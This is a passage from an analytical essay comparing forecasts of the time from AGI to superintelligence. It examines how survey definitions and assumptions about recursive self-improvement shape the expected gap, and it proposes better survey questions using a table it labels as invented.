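Brendan Halstead, the third author, adjusted both ends of the model's range for the time from automated coder to TED-AI. He gave each simulated takeoff a maximum length of two, five or ten years, or no maximum, with equal probability, because the model ignores the automation of hardware. He also gave a quarter of the takeoffs a minimum length of six months, because real research has more steps than any model includes.

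All these forecasts now assume that AI advances as fast as technically feasible. If a government stopped companies from building anything beyond TED-AI, the actual gap could be decades longer without proving the forecasts wrong.

### A demanding definition or a fast loop?

A forecaster could expect a short gap because they think AI will speed up its own development, or because the machine they call AGI is already close to superintelligent. Their definitions of AGI and superintelligence show which explanation is possible.

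| Forecast | First milestone | Second milestone | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Does most professions as well as a typical human | Greatly surpasses every human in most professions | 10% within 2 years, 75% within 30 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | Outperforms humans at every task | Vastly better than humans at all professions | 60% within 30 years |
| casens, October 2025 | Weak AGI | Superintelligent AI | Median of 2.7 years |
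| Lifland, December 2025 | Replaces a company's coders | Twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks | 30% within 1 year, 60% within 3 |

AI Impacts found a lower probability of a short gap than Müller and Bostrom did, even though its HLMI is much closer to superintelligence. This may be because its second milestone is also higher and its respondents resemble Müller and Bostrom's highly cited authors more than their AGI enthusiasts. Those authors said 50 percent, so among comparable people the stricter HLMI may have shortened the gap a little. But one side of that comparison has only 29 people, too few for a firm conclusion.

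The Metaculus forecast is easier to interpret because it starts from weak AGI, which is by name an undemanding standard. The short gap can't come from a high starting point, so the forecasters must expect fast progress. They needn't expect recursive self-improvement, however. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, it rises about 500-fold in 32.6 months, even if AI contributes nothing extra to research. Some forecasters may think that is enough to reach superintelligence.

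Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated in 2025 that people working without AI would need 95 years for the last step to superintelligence. They expect this step to be quick only because AI would be doing the work. TED-AI is a demanding definition of AGI, but most of the speed they expect comes from recursion.

The definition matters most when a forecast covers AGI alone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. To count as AGI in the survey, a system must beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100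 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

The institute reports no date for superintelligence, so these results give no gap. Using a date from Metaculus would put superintelligence two decades before the institute's experts expect AGI. In October 2025 Metaculus forecasters expected weak AGI in September 2027, and adding their median gap gives mid-2030 for superintelligence. Adding medians is no safer than subtracting them, but that can't explain a difference of twenty years. The two groups have different views and are also discussing different machines. A footnote in the institute's post describes its AGI as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which would already meet some definitions of superintelligence.

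Some descriptions of superintelligence include an explanation of how it would arise. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), another survey of experts, summarises Müller and Bostrom's result but describes superintelligence as HLMI that recursively improves itself. Müller and Bostrom's respondents had seen no such condition. Someone who expected superintelligence to come from larger models and more chips could answer "very likely" to the original question and "very unlikely" to one that included the condition.

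### Questions that would separate the two

A better survey would keep the second milestone fixed and vary the starting point and who does the research. Forecasters could estimate how long superintelligence would take to arrive after a machine matches the median worker at most cognitive tasks, and how long after one matches top experts at virtually all of them. They could then answer both questions again, assuming that people continue to do all AI research and computing power grows as before. The answers below are invented.

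| Forecaster | Starting point | If AI does the research | If people do the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Median worker | 10 years | 11 years |
| A | Top experts | 1 year | 13 months |
| B | Median worker | 3 years | 40 years |
| B | Top experts | 1 year | 25 years |

Suppose two forecasters both expect superintelligence to arrive one year after an AGI at the level of top experts. Forecaster A thinks such an AGI is already nearly superintelligent and that recursive self-improvement hardly matters. Forecaster B thinks the gap in ability is enormous and that AI will close it quickly by improving itself. A law that kept AI out of AI research would delay superintelligence by a month in A's view and by 24 years in B's.

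Survey organisers should ask each respondent for a range for the gap itself, because subtracting one forecast date from another can be misleading. The human standard should stay fixed, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's question, which uses human performance in 2025. The organisers must also specify whether forecasts should account for deliberate pauses, or some respondents will forecast technology and others politics. Since researchers' answers in 2023 depended so heavily on the framing, the organisers should assign different wordings at random and publish the results for each.
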